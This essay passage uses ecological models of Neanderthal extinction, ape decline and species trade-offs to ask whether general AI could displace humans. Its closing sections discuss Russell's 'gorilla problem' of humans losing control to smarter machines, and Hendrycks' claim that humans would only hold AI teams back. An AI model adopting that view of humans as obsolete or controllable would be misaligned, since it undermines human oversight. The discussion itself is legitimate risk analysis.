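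If luck decided the outcome, there should also have been some false starts, in which modern humans became fairly common and then declined. Modern humans were in the Levant by 120,000 years ago, and DNA from an eastern Neanderthal suggests interbreeding around 100,000 years ago, long before the final replacement. Kolodny and Feldman take this as evidence against modern humans having a strong advantage. But modern humans could have acquired one later, such as better tools.

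In Kolodny and Feldman's simulation, each territory can hold a band of either species but not both, so the two compete for space and their needs overlap completely. If Neanderthals had had land or food that modern humans couldn't use, chance alone would have taken far longer to eliminate a large population. The model therefore explains the disappearance without competitive superiority, but it still assumes a shared limiting resource.

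### The danger of being few

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans. They used the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and asked whether a small population might have died out by itself.

An Allee effect occurs when individuals do worse because there are too few others around. People in a sparse population may struggle to find a mate, enough partners for a hunt, or anyone to help with the children. Vaesen and colleagues modelled only the effect on births. If a third of women give birth each year in a large population, the share in a population of size N is

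share giving birth = (1/3) × N / (N + A),

where A is the strength of the Allee effect. The average interval between births is then 3 × (1 + A/N) years. With 1,000 people and A at 301, it rises from three years to about four, and the population died out within 10,000 years in all ten simulations. At 500 people the interval would be 4.8 years, so the decline feeds on itself. With A at 200, the interval starts at 3.6 years and chance decides whether the population survives.

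Inbreeding was a much weaker threat. If it harmed Neanderthals as much as researchers estimate it harms modern humans, it would have endangered only populations that began with about 50 people.

Four-year intervals between births are common among recent hunter-gatherers, and Vaesen and colleagues take this as a sign that the required effect is realistic. But many groups with four-year intervals are not dying out. The interval leads to extinction in the model because the simulated population's baseline growth is only about 0.8 percent a year. Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals.

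*Living on the edge* (2019) also found that small changes could have been enough to cause extinction. A fall of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children led to extinction in under 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4 percent did so in 10,000 years. A slight food shortage could have caused such a fall, but so could many other things, and archaeologists would be unlikely to detect a fall that small from the bones.

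Recent studies of Neanderthal populations give mixed evidence. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) reports that Neanderthals were genetically very similar to one another before they disappeared, as one would expect after a period of low numbers. But it also traces most late European Neanderthals to a group in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, whose descendants spread widely again, so they had recovered from at least one contraction. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP and Neanderthal territorial habitability* (2025) suggests that Neanderthal numbers fell even though the area of suitable land was stable or growing, possibly because groups had become cut off from one another.

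Allee effects complicate the ecological test for exclusion. In the basic equations, a species with no competitor grows fastest per head when it is rare. With a strong Allee effect, it may shrink when rare, even without competitors. So the Neanderthals' failure to recover doesn't prove that competitors were taking their food.

Vaesen and colleagues accept that modern humans may have hastened the disappearance by settling between Neanderthal groups, which would have made it harder for those groups to exchange mates. Neanderthals could then have disappeared because of modern humans even if the two never competed for food.

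### Absorption through interbreeding

The two-species equations also assume that everyone belongs to one population or the other, so they cannot represent a child with one Neanderthal parent and one modern human parent. If such children grew up and had families among modern humans, the Neanderthals could have dwindled as a separate population while leaving descendants. Ecologists would not call that competitive exclusion, even though only one population remained.

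Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculated how long complete absorption might take. If newcomers replace a fraction χ of a group's breeding adults in each wave of immigration, the Neanderthal share of its genes after j waves is

(1 − χ)ʲ.

When χ is one fifteenth, the Neanderthal share falls by half after ten waves and to 0.5 percent after 77. With 150 years between waves, 77 waves take about 11,500 years. Neither species needs an advantage, but the model assumes a practically unlimited supply of modern humans. It also implies that most late Neanderthal groups should have been heavily mixed.

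The known Neanderthal genomes don't show this pattern. A Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia, who lived about 40,000 years ago, had about 2 percent modern human ancestry, less than one from the Altai mountains who lived some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues reply that any recognisable Neanderthal from so late probably came from an unusually isolated group. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any late Neanderthal with little modern human ancestry can be counted as an exception.

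Interbreeding happened more than once. Amadei and colleagues cite genetic evidence that modern human genes entered Neanderthal populations as early as 250,000 to 200,000 years ago. The Neanderthal DNA in people outside sub-Saharan Africa came from a later period of contact. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) places this contact during the expansion between about 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Oase 1, the individual from Romania with a recent Neanderthal ancestor, shows that interbreeding continued until near the end of that period.

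Non-Africans today have about 2 percent Neanderthal ancestry, though the figure may have been 6 to 10 percent in the first generations after interbreeding, before natural selection removed some harmful genes. A low percentage alone doesn't rule out absorption, because if modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals fifty to one, a complete merger would also leave about 2 percent. But Neanderthal ancestry in early Europeans increased from southeast to northwest, and when Tsoupas and colleagues simulated modern humans' expansion, they found that strong reproductive isolation helped explain this gradient. So absorption was probably only a small part of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

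### The case for exclusion

The best evidence that modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance is its timing. According to the genetic studies that Vaesen and colleagues cite, Neanderthal populations had been small since about 400,000 years ago. If they had been equally likely to die out at any time since then, the chance that they would die out in the 5,000 years after modern humans arrived would have been between 1 and 2 percent. The risk was surely not constant, and modern humans may have spread more easily because Neanderthals were already in decline. Even so, it would be a remarkable coincidence if modern humans had played no part.

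It is much less clear that modern humans succeeded by leaving Neanderthals too little food. Every model that produces exclusion assumes that the two species needed the same food or territory, and most also give modern humans some advantage. Researchers have proposed many such advantages. Vaesen and colleagues cite an economic model by Horan, Bulte and Shogren, *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (2005), which attributes modern humans' success to trade among themselves, which did not benefit the Neanderthals.

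Competitive exclusion is a plausible but unproven explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that prey became scarcer where modern humans settled and that nearby Neanderthals declined as a result. The models show that modern humans need not have been much more capable than Neanderthals to replace them. If the two species depended on the same territories, a steady supply of migrants could have been enough.

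## Why great apes survive and why they are declining

Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have outlasted the Neanderthals, although Neanderthals were far more capable. This would not surprise an ecologist, because Neanderthals hunted much the same large animals as modern humans, at least in the colder parts of Europe, whereas apes mostly ate other foods and lived where few people settled. Yet most great apes are now declining because of people, who seldom want the food the apes eat.

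### How apes lasted beside people

*Dietary variability of western gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* found that gorillas at three sites ate very different plants but chose similar nutrients, taking carbohydrate from fruit and protein from herbs and leaves. People like fruit too, but they get little energy from leaves and stems, which a gorilla's large gut can ferment. When fruit was scarce, gorillas could fall back on food that human foragers did not eat.

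Even two kinds of ape can share a forest. The ranges of the central chimpanzee and the western lowland gorilla overlap by 97 percent in western equatorial Africa, according to *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018). But within that shared range, gorillas are abundant in swamp forest, where chimpanzees are scarce, and chimpanzees are most abundant along a chain of mountains from Equatorial Guinea to southern Congo.

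Few people live in these forests. The median population density in the places Strindberg and colleagues studied was 3.4 people per square kilometre, though about half of their surveys were in protected areas, where one would expect fewer people.

Apes also had to survive the ice ages, when much of tropical Africa became drier and the forest shrank. Barratt, Lester and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative estimates of glacial refugia for chimpanzees*, mapped where chimpanzees might have found refuges, places where habitat stayed suitable while it disappeared elsewhere. They built a model from the locations of living chimpanzees, temperature, rainfall and estimates of past human density, then used it to trace suitable habitat back 120,000 years. The method assumes that chimpanzees needed the same conditions then as they do now, an assumption Banks and colleagues also made about Neanderthals.

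In Mongabay's *Scientists look to chimps past to gauge their future under climate change* (2021), Barratt compared refuges to reservoirs that replenish neighbouring areas once the climate stabilises. The animals can only return to those areas if there is forest there. Rain can restore a forest that has dried out, but not one that has been replaced by an oil palm plantation.

### How the decline works

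When a company clears forest for a plantation, it lowers the land's carrying capacity for apes by leaving less food and fewer trees to nest in. *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations* describes orangutans that lose their forest and turn up in fields and villages, where people often injure or kill them.

Roads and mines spread the damage into forest that nobody has cleared. *Primates in peril* explains that mining draws in migrants, who then log, settle and hunt in the forest. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, miners come for minerals, which gorillas do not use, but they live on wild meat and hunt gorillas around their camps. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues, 2016) reported this hunting and estimated that Grauer's gorilla had declined by 80 percent.

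People can also infect apes with human diseases. Ebola has killed many gorillas and chimpanzees, but apes can catch it from other wild animals, so outbreaks can start without human contact. Strindberg and colleagues found significantly fewer of both gorillas and chimpanzees where researchers suspected an Ebola outbreak in the previous twenty years.

Most animals that people hunt replace their losses faster than apes do. A female orangutan typically gives birth once every seven or eight years. Voigt, who led a large study of Bornean orangutans, told the forestry research centre CIFOR (2018) that slow reproduction is one reason they are so vulnerable. Suppose a group of 100 orangutans includes 28 breeding females, and each has an infant every seven years, so the group has four births a year. If three orangutans die of natural causes each year, the group will shrink if people kill more than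 one a year.

We can add hunting to the equation for a species growing alone. If people kill a fraction h of the population each year, then

growth = rN × (1 − N/K) − hN,

and the population settles at **K × (1 − h/r)**, or dies out if h is at least as large as r. The table compares an ape that can grow by at most 4 percent a year with an animal that can grow by 40 percent. Both have a carrying capacity of 1,000 before anyone clears the forest.

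| Forest | Share killed each year | Slow breeder settles at | Fast breeder settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| All standing | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All standing | 2% | 500 | 950 |
| Half cleared | 2% | 250 | 475 |
| All standing | 4% | 0 | 900 |

Clearing forest reduces the apes' carrying capacity, K, and hunting adds h. The equation has no term for how much of the apes' food people eat, so people can eliminate these slow-breeding animals without eating any of it.

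Forest clearance is competition for land in a broad sense, but comparing how well each species uses wild fruit would predict the wrong winner. An orangutan can live where fruit is too sparse to feed a person, so it has the lower R* for fruit. Planters displace it anyway by removing the fruit trees and growing something else. This habitat conversion can ruin a species even if its diet doesn't overlap with the newcomer's.

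Using a forest harms orangutans less than clearing it does. More than 75 percent of Borneo's wild orangutans live in forests that people also use for timber, according to *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia*, and orangutans can survive light logging. One group of commercial forest reserves in Sabah held about 4,500 orangutans in 2002. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* calculated, without accounting for hunting, that orangutans would largely disappear from 49 percent of their Bornean range if landholders cleared the plantation concessions and the unprotected land outside any concession.

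### Counting apes by their nests

Apes are hard to see in dense forest, so researchers usually count the nests that apes build to sleep in. A team walks along a set line and records every nest. To estimate the number of apes from the nest count, researchers need to know how often an ape builds a nest and how long a nest lasts, which varies with the weather. They can detect a change between two surveys of one site more reliably than they can estimate a total, as long as nests decay at about the same rate in both surveys.

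In *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*, Kühl, Sop and colleagues (2017) compared nests per kilometre at 20 West African sites, each surveyed twice, and found a significant fall at 12. One statistical model gave an average decline of about 6 percent a year and another gave 7.1 percent. The researchers combined the two to estimate that western chimpanzees had declined by 80.2 percent between 1990 and 2014.

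That figure is much less certain than the title suggests. The first model's 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no decline to a decline of 35 percent a year. Compounding an average rate can also overstate the loss. The Fouta Djallon highlands of Guinea held about 70 percent of the chimpanzees at the 20 sites, and the surveys found no clear change there. Suppose 70 chimpanzees live where numbers are stable, and 30 live where numbers fall by 20 percent a year. The average decline is 6 percent a year, which compounds to 77 percent over 24 years, even though at least 70 chimpanzees remain. The real loss depends on how many chimpanzees the declining sites held in 1990.

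Some of those sites undoubtedly suffered severe losses. Researchers estimated that Duékoué, a state forest in Côte d'Ivoire, had 356 chimpanzees in 1990, and in 2007 they found none. Marahoué National Park had an estimated 1,407 in 1990 and, by 2015, probably none.

Kühl and colleagues estimated that about 35,000 remained, based on surveys covering some 40 percent of the range. A later census, described in WCS's *Sweeping Census Provides New Population Estimate For Western Chimpanzees*, estimated 52,800. The estimate rose because the census used 58 sets of survey data to map chimpanzee density across the whole range, including areas the earlier total had missed, not because the population had recovered. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* is more recent but still relies on the 52,800 figure, although the surveys behind it ended in 2016.

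*Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans* (Voigt, Wich and colleagues, 2018) combined nest surveys with satellite maps of land cover. Surveyors recorded 36,555 nests, and the number per kilometre fell from 22 to 10 between 1999 and 2015, according to Valley News. The researchers' best estimate was that Borneo had lost 148,500 orangutans.

Orangutan numbers fell fastest where people had cleared the forest, but most of the losses were in forest that was still standing, because far more orangutans lived there. If a cleared area loses 90 of 100 orangutans and an intact one loses 400 of 1,000, the cleared area's population falls faster, but the intact area loses more orangutans.

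Voigt and colleagues inferred from orangutan losses in standing forest that people were killing many of the animals. Wich told Bower, in *In Borneo, hunting emerges as a key threat to endangered orangutans*, that killing was probably the greatest threat. The inference is based on nests and maps, but other evidence makes it plausible. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* cites an estimate that people kill several thousand Bornean orangutans a year and eat about half of them. Borneo lost an average of about 9,300 orangutans a year, so killing on that scale could explain a large part of the decline.

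The orangutan totals are less reliable than the trend. News reports said that about half the population had gone, which would leave roughly 148,500. But CIFOR put the number remaining at 70,000, which would mean that Borneo had lost two thirds. *In 16 years, Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans* (2018), a press release about the study, noted that only 38 of the 64 separate surviving groups had more than 100 members, the usual minimum for a viable population.

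The largest of these surveys covers western equatorial Africa and uses data from 59 sites and 61,000 person-days of fieldwork between 2003 and 2013. Strindberg and colleagues estimated that the region had 361,900 western lowland gorillas and 128,800 central chimpanzees in 2013, both well above earlier estimates. Gorilla numbers had fallen by 19.4 percent in eight years. They found no significant change in chimpanzee numbers, but the confidence interval for the chimpanzee estimate runs from 114,000 to 317,000, so a moderate decline could easily have gone undetected.

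They also tested which factors predicted how common apes were. In areas without guards, gorillas became scarcer closer to roads, while in areas with guards they became slightly more common. Conservationists may have placed guards where gorillas were already doing well, so the comparison doesn't prove that guards caused the whole difference. Still, it suggests that the danger near a road comes mainly from the hunters who use it. Both apes were also significantly more common where local people had a taboo against eating them.

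Two studies suggest that the pressure will increase. *Predicting range shifts of African apes under global change scenarios* (Carvalho et al., 2021) combined climate, land use and human population growth, and projected that African apes would lose 85 to 94 percent of their range by 2050 if they could not move into newly suitable areas. Moving could offset some of this loss, but apes spread slowly. *Threat of mining to African great apes* (Junker et al., 2024) compared the locations of existing and planned mines with maps of ape density, and estimated that up to a third of Africa's great apes, nearly 180,000 animals, could be at risk. This figure measures exposure and is not a forecast of deaths, because it includes apes up to 50 kilometres from a mine to allow for effects such as new roads and settlers.

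### Land nobody wants and land someone protects

Many apes are alive because nobody has yet found a profitable use for their land, or an easy way into it. About 59 percent of western lowland gorillas live where no guards protect them. The vast swamps of northern Congo are a stronghold, and what has best protected them so far is that they are hard to enter or use. A new road or a higher price for palm oil could end this safety, even if people's attitudes to gorillas stayed the same.

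The chimpanzees of the Fouta Djallon survive among small farms because the Fulani, the largest ethnic group there, traditionally believe that chimpanzees are the ancestors of humans and don't kill or eat them. But the region also has the world's largest deposits of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and Kühl and colleagues expected open-pit mines to spread through much of the chimpanzees' habitat. The farmers' taboo keeps h low, but mining can still lower K by destroying habitat.

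Legal protection works only if someone enforces it. Marahoué was a national park but still lost its forest and its chimpanzees. Kühl and colleagues found good evidence for only two ways to make protected areas resist such threats: strict law enforcement with ranger patrols, and the long-term presence of researchers or tourists.

Mountain gorillas live in two small areas of highland forest surrounded by densely populated farmland. In the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, censuses counted about 250 gorillas in the early 1980s and about 600 in 2015–2016. Rangers remove snares and visit some groups every day, vets treat sick or injured gorillas, and tourists pay to see them. *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) found that groups with daily human contact had grown by about 4 percent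 a year over several decades, while the other groups had declined slightly. Both sets of groups lived in the same mountains, so this is better evidence for intensive protection than a comparison between distant forests.

This protection is expensive, and it covers only a few hundred animals in each area. The parks also have fixed boundaries, so the gorillas' numbers can't grow indefinitely unless people give them more land.

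### Russell's gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the "gorilla problem". Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future except the one humans allow them. Russell asked whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. Humans could lose control even if machines didn't share their niche or drive them extinct.

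The apes support his concern, because they show that having a different niche from a stronger species does not guarantee safety. Humans and orangutans can eat different things for thousands of years before humans find a use for the land under the orangutans' trees. An AI that never eats could likewise harm people by converting the farmland they depend on. This could happen only if the AI or its owners wanted the land, and we can't infer from the history of apes whether they will.

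But the apes are poor evidence that greater intelligence alone causes a decline. People were already much more intelligent than chimpanzees 20,000 years ago, yet *Human-Borne Pathogens* cites an estimate that about a million chimpanzees were alive at the start of the twentieth century. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* puts the current number below 460,000. Human intelligence presumably changed little over that century, while the human population, its tools and its demand for timber, minerals and crops grew enormously. Intelligence also can't explain why chimpanzees remained numerous in the Fouta Djallon but disappeared from most of Côte d'Ivoire. That difference came from what people wanted, how many of them there were, and what their customs and laws stopped them from doing.

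A separate niche probably protects the weaker side for less time when the stronger side grows faster. Apes had tens of thousands of years before human demand reached most of their forests. People might have much less time if machines can multiply faster than human populations do.

People also design AI, so they can influence its goals in a way that the gorillas' ancestors could not influence human values. Russell argued that developers should build AI that aims to satisfy human preferences but remains uncertain about what they are, so that it will defer to people.

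If people survived only because AI chose to protect them, their position might resemble that of mountain gorillas. The number of gorillas in the Virunga mountains has more than doubled, but park authorities still decide where their forest ends and how many tourists may visit.

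## Trade-offs that protect specialists, and whether general AI escapes them

In most organisms, each strength comes with some weakness, which often leaves room for other species. An orangutan, for example, can live on fruit too sparse to feed a person, but it can't cut down a forest. The argument from competitive exclusion works only if an AI has no such weaknesses, or at least none that would let humans make a living. Whether anyone could build such an AI depends on trade-offs, the limits that make a gain in one ability come with a loss in another.

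### Why no organism is best at everything

In 1979 the ecologist Richard Law used the name "Darwinian demon" for an imaginary organism that is best at everything that affects fitness because it faces no trade-offs. It would breed from birth, produce unlimited offspring and never die of old age. Few species that needed the same resources could survive alongside it for long. Uchmanski (2006) proposed common duckweed as a real candidate, because millions of these tiny floating plants can cover a whole pond. But duckweed spreads like this on small, fertile waters, and it does not displace trees on land.

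Real organisms fall short mainly because their energy, time and space are limited. In *Trade offs*, Garland (2014) gives the example of a turtle, which can use the same energy and the same room inside her shell to produce more eggs or larger eggs, but not both. Body shape imposes limits too. Long, thin leg bones make a cheetah fast but break more easily than a lion's, so a cheetah is worse at bringing down large prey. Extra energy doesn't remove every limit. As *The Danaid Theory of Aging* points out, a body can't repair damage it fails to detect.

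*Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* concludes that trade-offs are universal, so a Darwinian demon, an organism that maximizes every component of fitness at once, cannot evolve. Garland is more cautious and describes exceptions that matter for AI. An animal that finds more food may have both more offspring and larger ones. A new body plan can also change the trade-offs, as wings did for birds and bats.

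Trade-offs can also be hidden by large differences in overall ability. Garland remembers that some children in his school's physical education classes were good at sport in general and others weren't, so speed and stamina seemed to go together. The trade-off shows up when everyone in the comparison is close to the limit, as among Olympic athletes, where the best sprinters are not the best marathon runners.

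### The universal trade-off hypothesis

Suppose we plot species by how well they compete for a resource and how fast they spread. If these abilities trade off, the points lie along a downward-sloping line, and no species beats another at both. With more than two abilities, the line becomes a surface. A newcomer above the surface would beat some existing species at every ability plotted.

Tilman (2011), in *Diversification, Biotic Interchange, and the Universal Trade-Off Hypothesis*, suggested that similar species from different parts of the world all lie on the same trade-off surface, even after evolving apart for millions of years. His evidence comes from fossils of molluscs, mammals, trees and other groups that met when formerly isolated regions became connected. With rare exceptions, ecologically similar species then coexisted for a million years or more. If species from one region had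 an all-round advantage, they should have eliminated their rivals much sooner. Because this evidence includes mammals, it counts against Moravec's analogy between robots and the northern mammals that invaded South America.

Tilman presented the hypothesis as a possibility that needed more work. Fossils can show that two similar species lived in the same region for a long time, but rarely what limited their numbers. Researchers have also failed to find at least one trade-off that ecologists have often assumed, in which some species do best when food is scarce and others when it is abundant, like the two species in the earlier R* example. According to climatechange.ie's *Biodiversity hypothesis called into question*, an analysis of more than 500 species found that this trade-off could not explain their diversity. Some other trade-off might, but if supporters of the hypothesis can always propose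 another one, they are repeating the habit that Hardin's critics complained about.

### Strong competitors and fast colonisers

A simple model illustrates one trade-off. A landscape has many sites, each with room for one plant. Species 1, the stronger competitor, takes over any site where it lands, including one that species 2 already occupies. Species 2 can settle only on empty sites. Plants of both species die at a rate m per year. The colonisation rate c is the number of new sites that one plant's seeds would win each year if every site were open to them.

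If p₁ is the share of sites that species 1 holds, then

growth of species 1 = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁,

which is zero when **p₁ = 1 − m/c₁**. That leaves a share m/c₁ empty.

Now a few plants of species 2 arrive. Each colonizes new sites at a rate of c₂ × m/c₁. It dies at rate m and loses its site to species 1 at rate c₁p₁, which equals c₁ − m, so its total loss rate is c₁. Species 2 can grow only if c₂ × m/c₁ is greater than c₁, which means **c₂ > c₁²/m**.

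With m at 0.1, the requirement rises steeply as the stronger species gets better at spreading:

| Stronger species' colonisation rate | Share of sites it fills | Rate the weaker species needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | above 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 75% | above 1.6 |
| 1 | 90% | above 10 |

In the first row, the weaker species survives by spreading a little more than twice as fast as the stronger one. In the last row, it has to spread more than ten times as fast, because there are fewer empty sites and it loses the ones it holds sooner. A stronger competitor that also spreads quickly would take away the weaker species' advantage. Plants rarely do both well, because energy spent on roots or height can't go into seeds.

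*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) shows how people can give a plant both advantages. Farmers and gardeners sow some foreign species year after year, which spreads them far faster than they could spread by themselves. Imported plants also tend to leave their diseases behind. Across 473 European plant species that have settled in the United States, an average of 84 percent fewer fungi and 24 percent fewer viruses infect each species there than in Europe.

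Either kind of help can be enough to exclude a rival. In the first row of the table, the weaker species needs a colonisation rate above 0.4 to persist. If the stronger species escapes its diseases and its death rate falls to 0.05, that threshold rises to 1. If planters instead add the stronger species to the sites it doesn't hold, at a rate of 5 percent a year, the threshold rises to about 0.77.

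Catford and colleagues simulated communities of twenty species and gave the tenth-best competitor a supply of seeds from outside. Three species died out when the supply was 0.025, five at 0.05 and seven at 0.1. All of them were weaker competitors than the species receiving the seeds, and they declined gradually. This is a theoretical result, and most introduced species never become dominant. But it shows that an outside supply of seeds can let a species escape a trade-off without any improvement in its own biology.

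The model is hard to test by counting plants. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, proved that it can reproduce any set of abundances, whichever species one assumes is the stronger competitor. For example, if two species each hold a quarter of the sites, colonisation rates of 1.33 and 2.67 times the death rate would produce those abundances. But if no species can colonise faster than 100 times the death rate, the model requires more than a tenth of the sites to be empty, so a fuller landscape would need another explanation. For landscapes with more empty sites than that, researchers have to measure the rates directly to test the model.

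The trade-off also depends on the landscape. *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities* describes a chip with 85 tiny chambers joined by corridors, in which the bacterium *E. coli* colonises faster and *P. aeruginosa* competes better. This distinction disappears without separate patches, because neither species can reach a new patch first.

### The case for specialised AI

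Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI faces the same pressure to specialise as organisms do. They say that even humans aren't general, and only seem so because we don't notice the things we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, and people can't echolocate as bats do.

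Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these. This seems right for the purposes of competition, because two populations compete precisely when something is in limited supply.

Goldfeder and colleagues' theoretical case for specialisation rests mainly on the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no single learning method is best for every problem. They add that a system with finite energy can give only a vanishing amount to each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many. Another problem is negative transfer, in which training one model on several tasks makes it worse at some of them because the tasks require conflicting changes to its internal settings. The paper's leading example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold,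 an AI system designed to predict the shapes of proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either, unless it developed specialised parts.

The energy argument for specialisation is weaker the more real tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten jobs requires nine units of training in shared skills, such as reading and arithmetic, and one unit in skills specific to that job. Ten separate specialists need 100 units in total. A single generalist needs nine units for the shared skills and ten for the rest, or 19, and could use the other 81 to improve. If the jobs had nothing in common, the generalist would need 100 units too, and negative transfer might make it worse than the specialists.

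### Whether real problems resemble one another

The best-known no-free-lunch theorem concerns a learner that sees some examples with yes-or-no labels and has to guess the labels of new ones. Averaged over every possible way of labelling them, every learner is right exactly half the time. Suppose a thousand red berries have all been sweet. In half of the logically possible worlds where that has happened, the next red berry is sweet, and in the other half it is sour, so the first thousand don't help predict it. A learner that expected every pattern to reverse would do as well as one that expected patterns to continue.

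The theorem averages over all possible worlds, but people live in only one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, made this reply precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Nearly all random strings have high complexity, and fewer than one in a million can be shortened by even 21 bits. The theorem's average is therefore almost entirely over patternless data, from which nothing could learn. Real data usually have patterns, so a computer can compress them.

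Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a specialised design can work outside its speciality. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed to recognise photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned from them, apparently because the networks tend to learn simple patterns and the data tend to contain them. The researchers also point out that one type of network, the transformer, can now do many jobs that once needed separate designs.

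This is a good answer to anyone who uses the theorems to rule out a broadly capable AI, but it doesn't show that one trained system will be the best at everything. Engineers can train two systems of the same design, one on proteins and the other on conversation, much as two people with similar brains can become a surgeon and a plumber.

In computer chess, the more general method produced the better player. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could play only chess. Hendrycks notes that AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and could also master other games such as Go, would easily have defeated it. But AlphaZero trained separately for each game, so each trained version was still a specialist.

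Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods using more computing power tend to beat those relying on human knowledge of a subject. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, they say, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

### Which limits AI can loosen

Leimar (2001), in *Evolutionary Change and Darwinian Demons*, used Law's term "Darwinian demon" differently, for an imaginary being that chooses which mutations appear but has no influence over natural selection afterwards. He concluded that the demon could most likely produce any viable organism. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can choose a design deliberately instead of waiting for a useful accident. They aren't constrained by the size of a birth canal, as the evolution of larger brains was, but their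 designs still have to run on real machines.

**Breadth against skill.** A developer can reduce the drawbacks of breadth by sending each request to the part of a system that handles it best. This is called routing, and some models do it internally. A model that has 100 specialised blocks and uses two for each word does about as much computing as a two-block model, though it still needs enough memory for all 100. A general model could also call on a separate specialist such as AlphaFold, as a human biologist does. Goldfeder and colleagues count routing as evidence for specialisation, and technically it is, but it would make little difference to someone competing with the whole system for work.

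More computing power can also hide the trade-off. A larger model with more training may beat a smaller one at almost everything, like the athletic children in Garland's class, but that doesn't prove that a model can gain breadth without losing some skill at particular tasks. To find out, researchers would need to compare a generalist and a specialist built with the same amount of computing power.

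According to Hendrycks, computer processors work between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, a machine would have 11 days' worth of thinking time for each second. But this compares the speed of components, and a large model may need an enormous number of calculations to write one word. A company can often speed up an answer by using more chips, but those chips are then unavailable to other customers.

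**Size against energy use.** Bardi's point that brains need much less energy than computers concerns power, the energy used per second, but the energy used per finished task matters more for competition. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a resting body on about 100. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a report, and a server drawing 1,000 watts produces an equally good one in a minute. The server uses about 17 watt-hours and the person's body about 100. If the server instead needs an hour of drafting and checking, it uses 1,000 watt-hours, ten times as much as the person.

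So neither people nor AI has to be more efficient at every task. A larger model uses more energy per word but may need fewer attempts, which means it could use less energy than a smaller one on hard problems and more on easy ones. People also have to eat when they aren't working, so someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day and works eight hours needs about 290 watt-hours of food per hour worked. These figures leave out the energy needed to train the model, cool the server, and grow and cook the food. Even if AI used very little energy per task, its total use could grow if its owners ran many more copies.

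**Digital against physical work.** AI's abilities have long been surprisingly uneven. Moravec's paradox is that chess is easier than walking for computers, while the reverse is true for most people. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, which has shaped humans to move around for far longer than to play chess. They also mention a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

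Success at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that an AI can do housework. It may be weak evidence even for office work, where an AI has to use programs designed for human eyes and hands. Still, an AI that learns to use a screen and keyboard can do a new office job on existing computers, whereas housework requires a robot with motors, a battery and a body that somebody has to build.

The ease of copying AI matters most for the colonisation model. A plant has to divide its energy between competing and making seeds. A developer pays to train a model once and can then copy the finished file for almost nothing, so a more skilful model needn't spread more slowly. Hendrycks contrasts this with humans, who need nine months to produce a child and around twenty years to raise and educate it. Companies also install new copies wherever they expect a profit, however many already run nearby, just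 as farmers sow foreign grasses.

Copying an AI removes the delay in spreading a skill, but each copy needs chips to run on, and chips in use for one task can't do another at the same time. How quickly AI can take on physical work also depends on how quickly factories can make robots. Production could be slow at first, though probably not for as long as it takes to raise a person.

### Many specialists and one generalist

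Even if specialised AI always beats general AI, people may not benefit. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems to work together, as warriors, nurses and technicians do in an army, and to do better than a group of identical members. He grants that AI systems might at first include humans for variety, but he thinks humans would later only hold the group back, like toddlers on a jury.

Ecologists usually think specialisation leaves room for other species. MacArthur's five warbler species could live in the same trees because each used a different part. But a sixth species that hunted a little in every part would have faced a specialist competitor in each one. Humans could end up in a similar position, facing expert AI competition in every kind of work.

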